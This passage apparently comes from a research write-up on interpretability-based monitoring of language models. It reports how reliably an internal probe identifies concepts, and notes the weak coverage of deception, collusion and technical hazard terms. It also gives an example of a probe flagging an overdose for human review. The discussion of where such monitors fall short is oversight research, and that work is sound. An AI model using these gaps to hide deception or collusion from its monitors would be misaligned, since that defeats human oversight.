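Even short, common words can give very different results. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the model correctly identified *programming* in 99.7% of cases and *fear* in 10.2%, and showed little or no ability to identify *bread*. The model also often answered *programming* when the researchers had added something else. Differences this large make it risky to generalise from a few words to concepts such as *prompt injection*, whatever their token count.

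### Chemical, biological and security terms

The word lists for deception and collusion consist mostly of everyday words. Research on chemical, biological or cybersecurity risks also needs technical terms, which the filter is especially likely to remove.

Common words may still reveal that a model has recognised a hazard. In one example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a user reports taking Tylenol and says the pain is gone. When the dose is 1,000 mg, the J-lens shows *safe* and *maximum*. When it is a dangerous 8,000 mg, the J-lens shows *unsafe*, *dangerous* and *WARNING* before the user has finished the message. These words could be enough to send a conversation to a human reviewer, but a researcher could not tell from them whether the model had represented the specific danger, liver damage.
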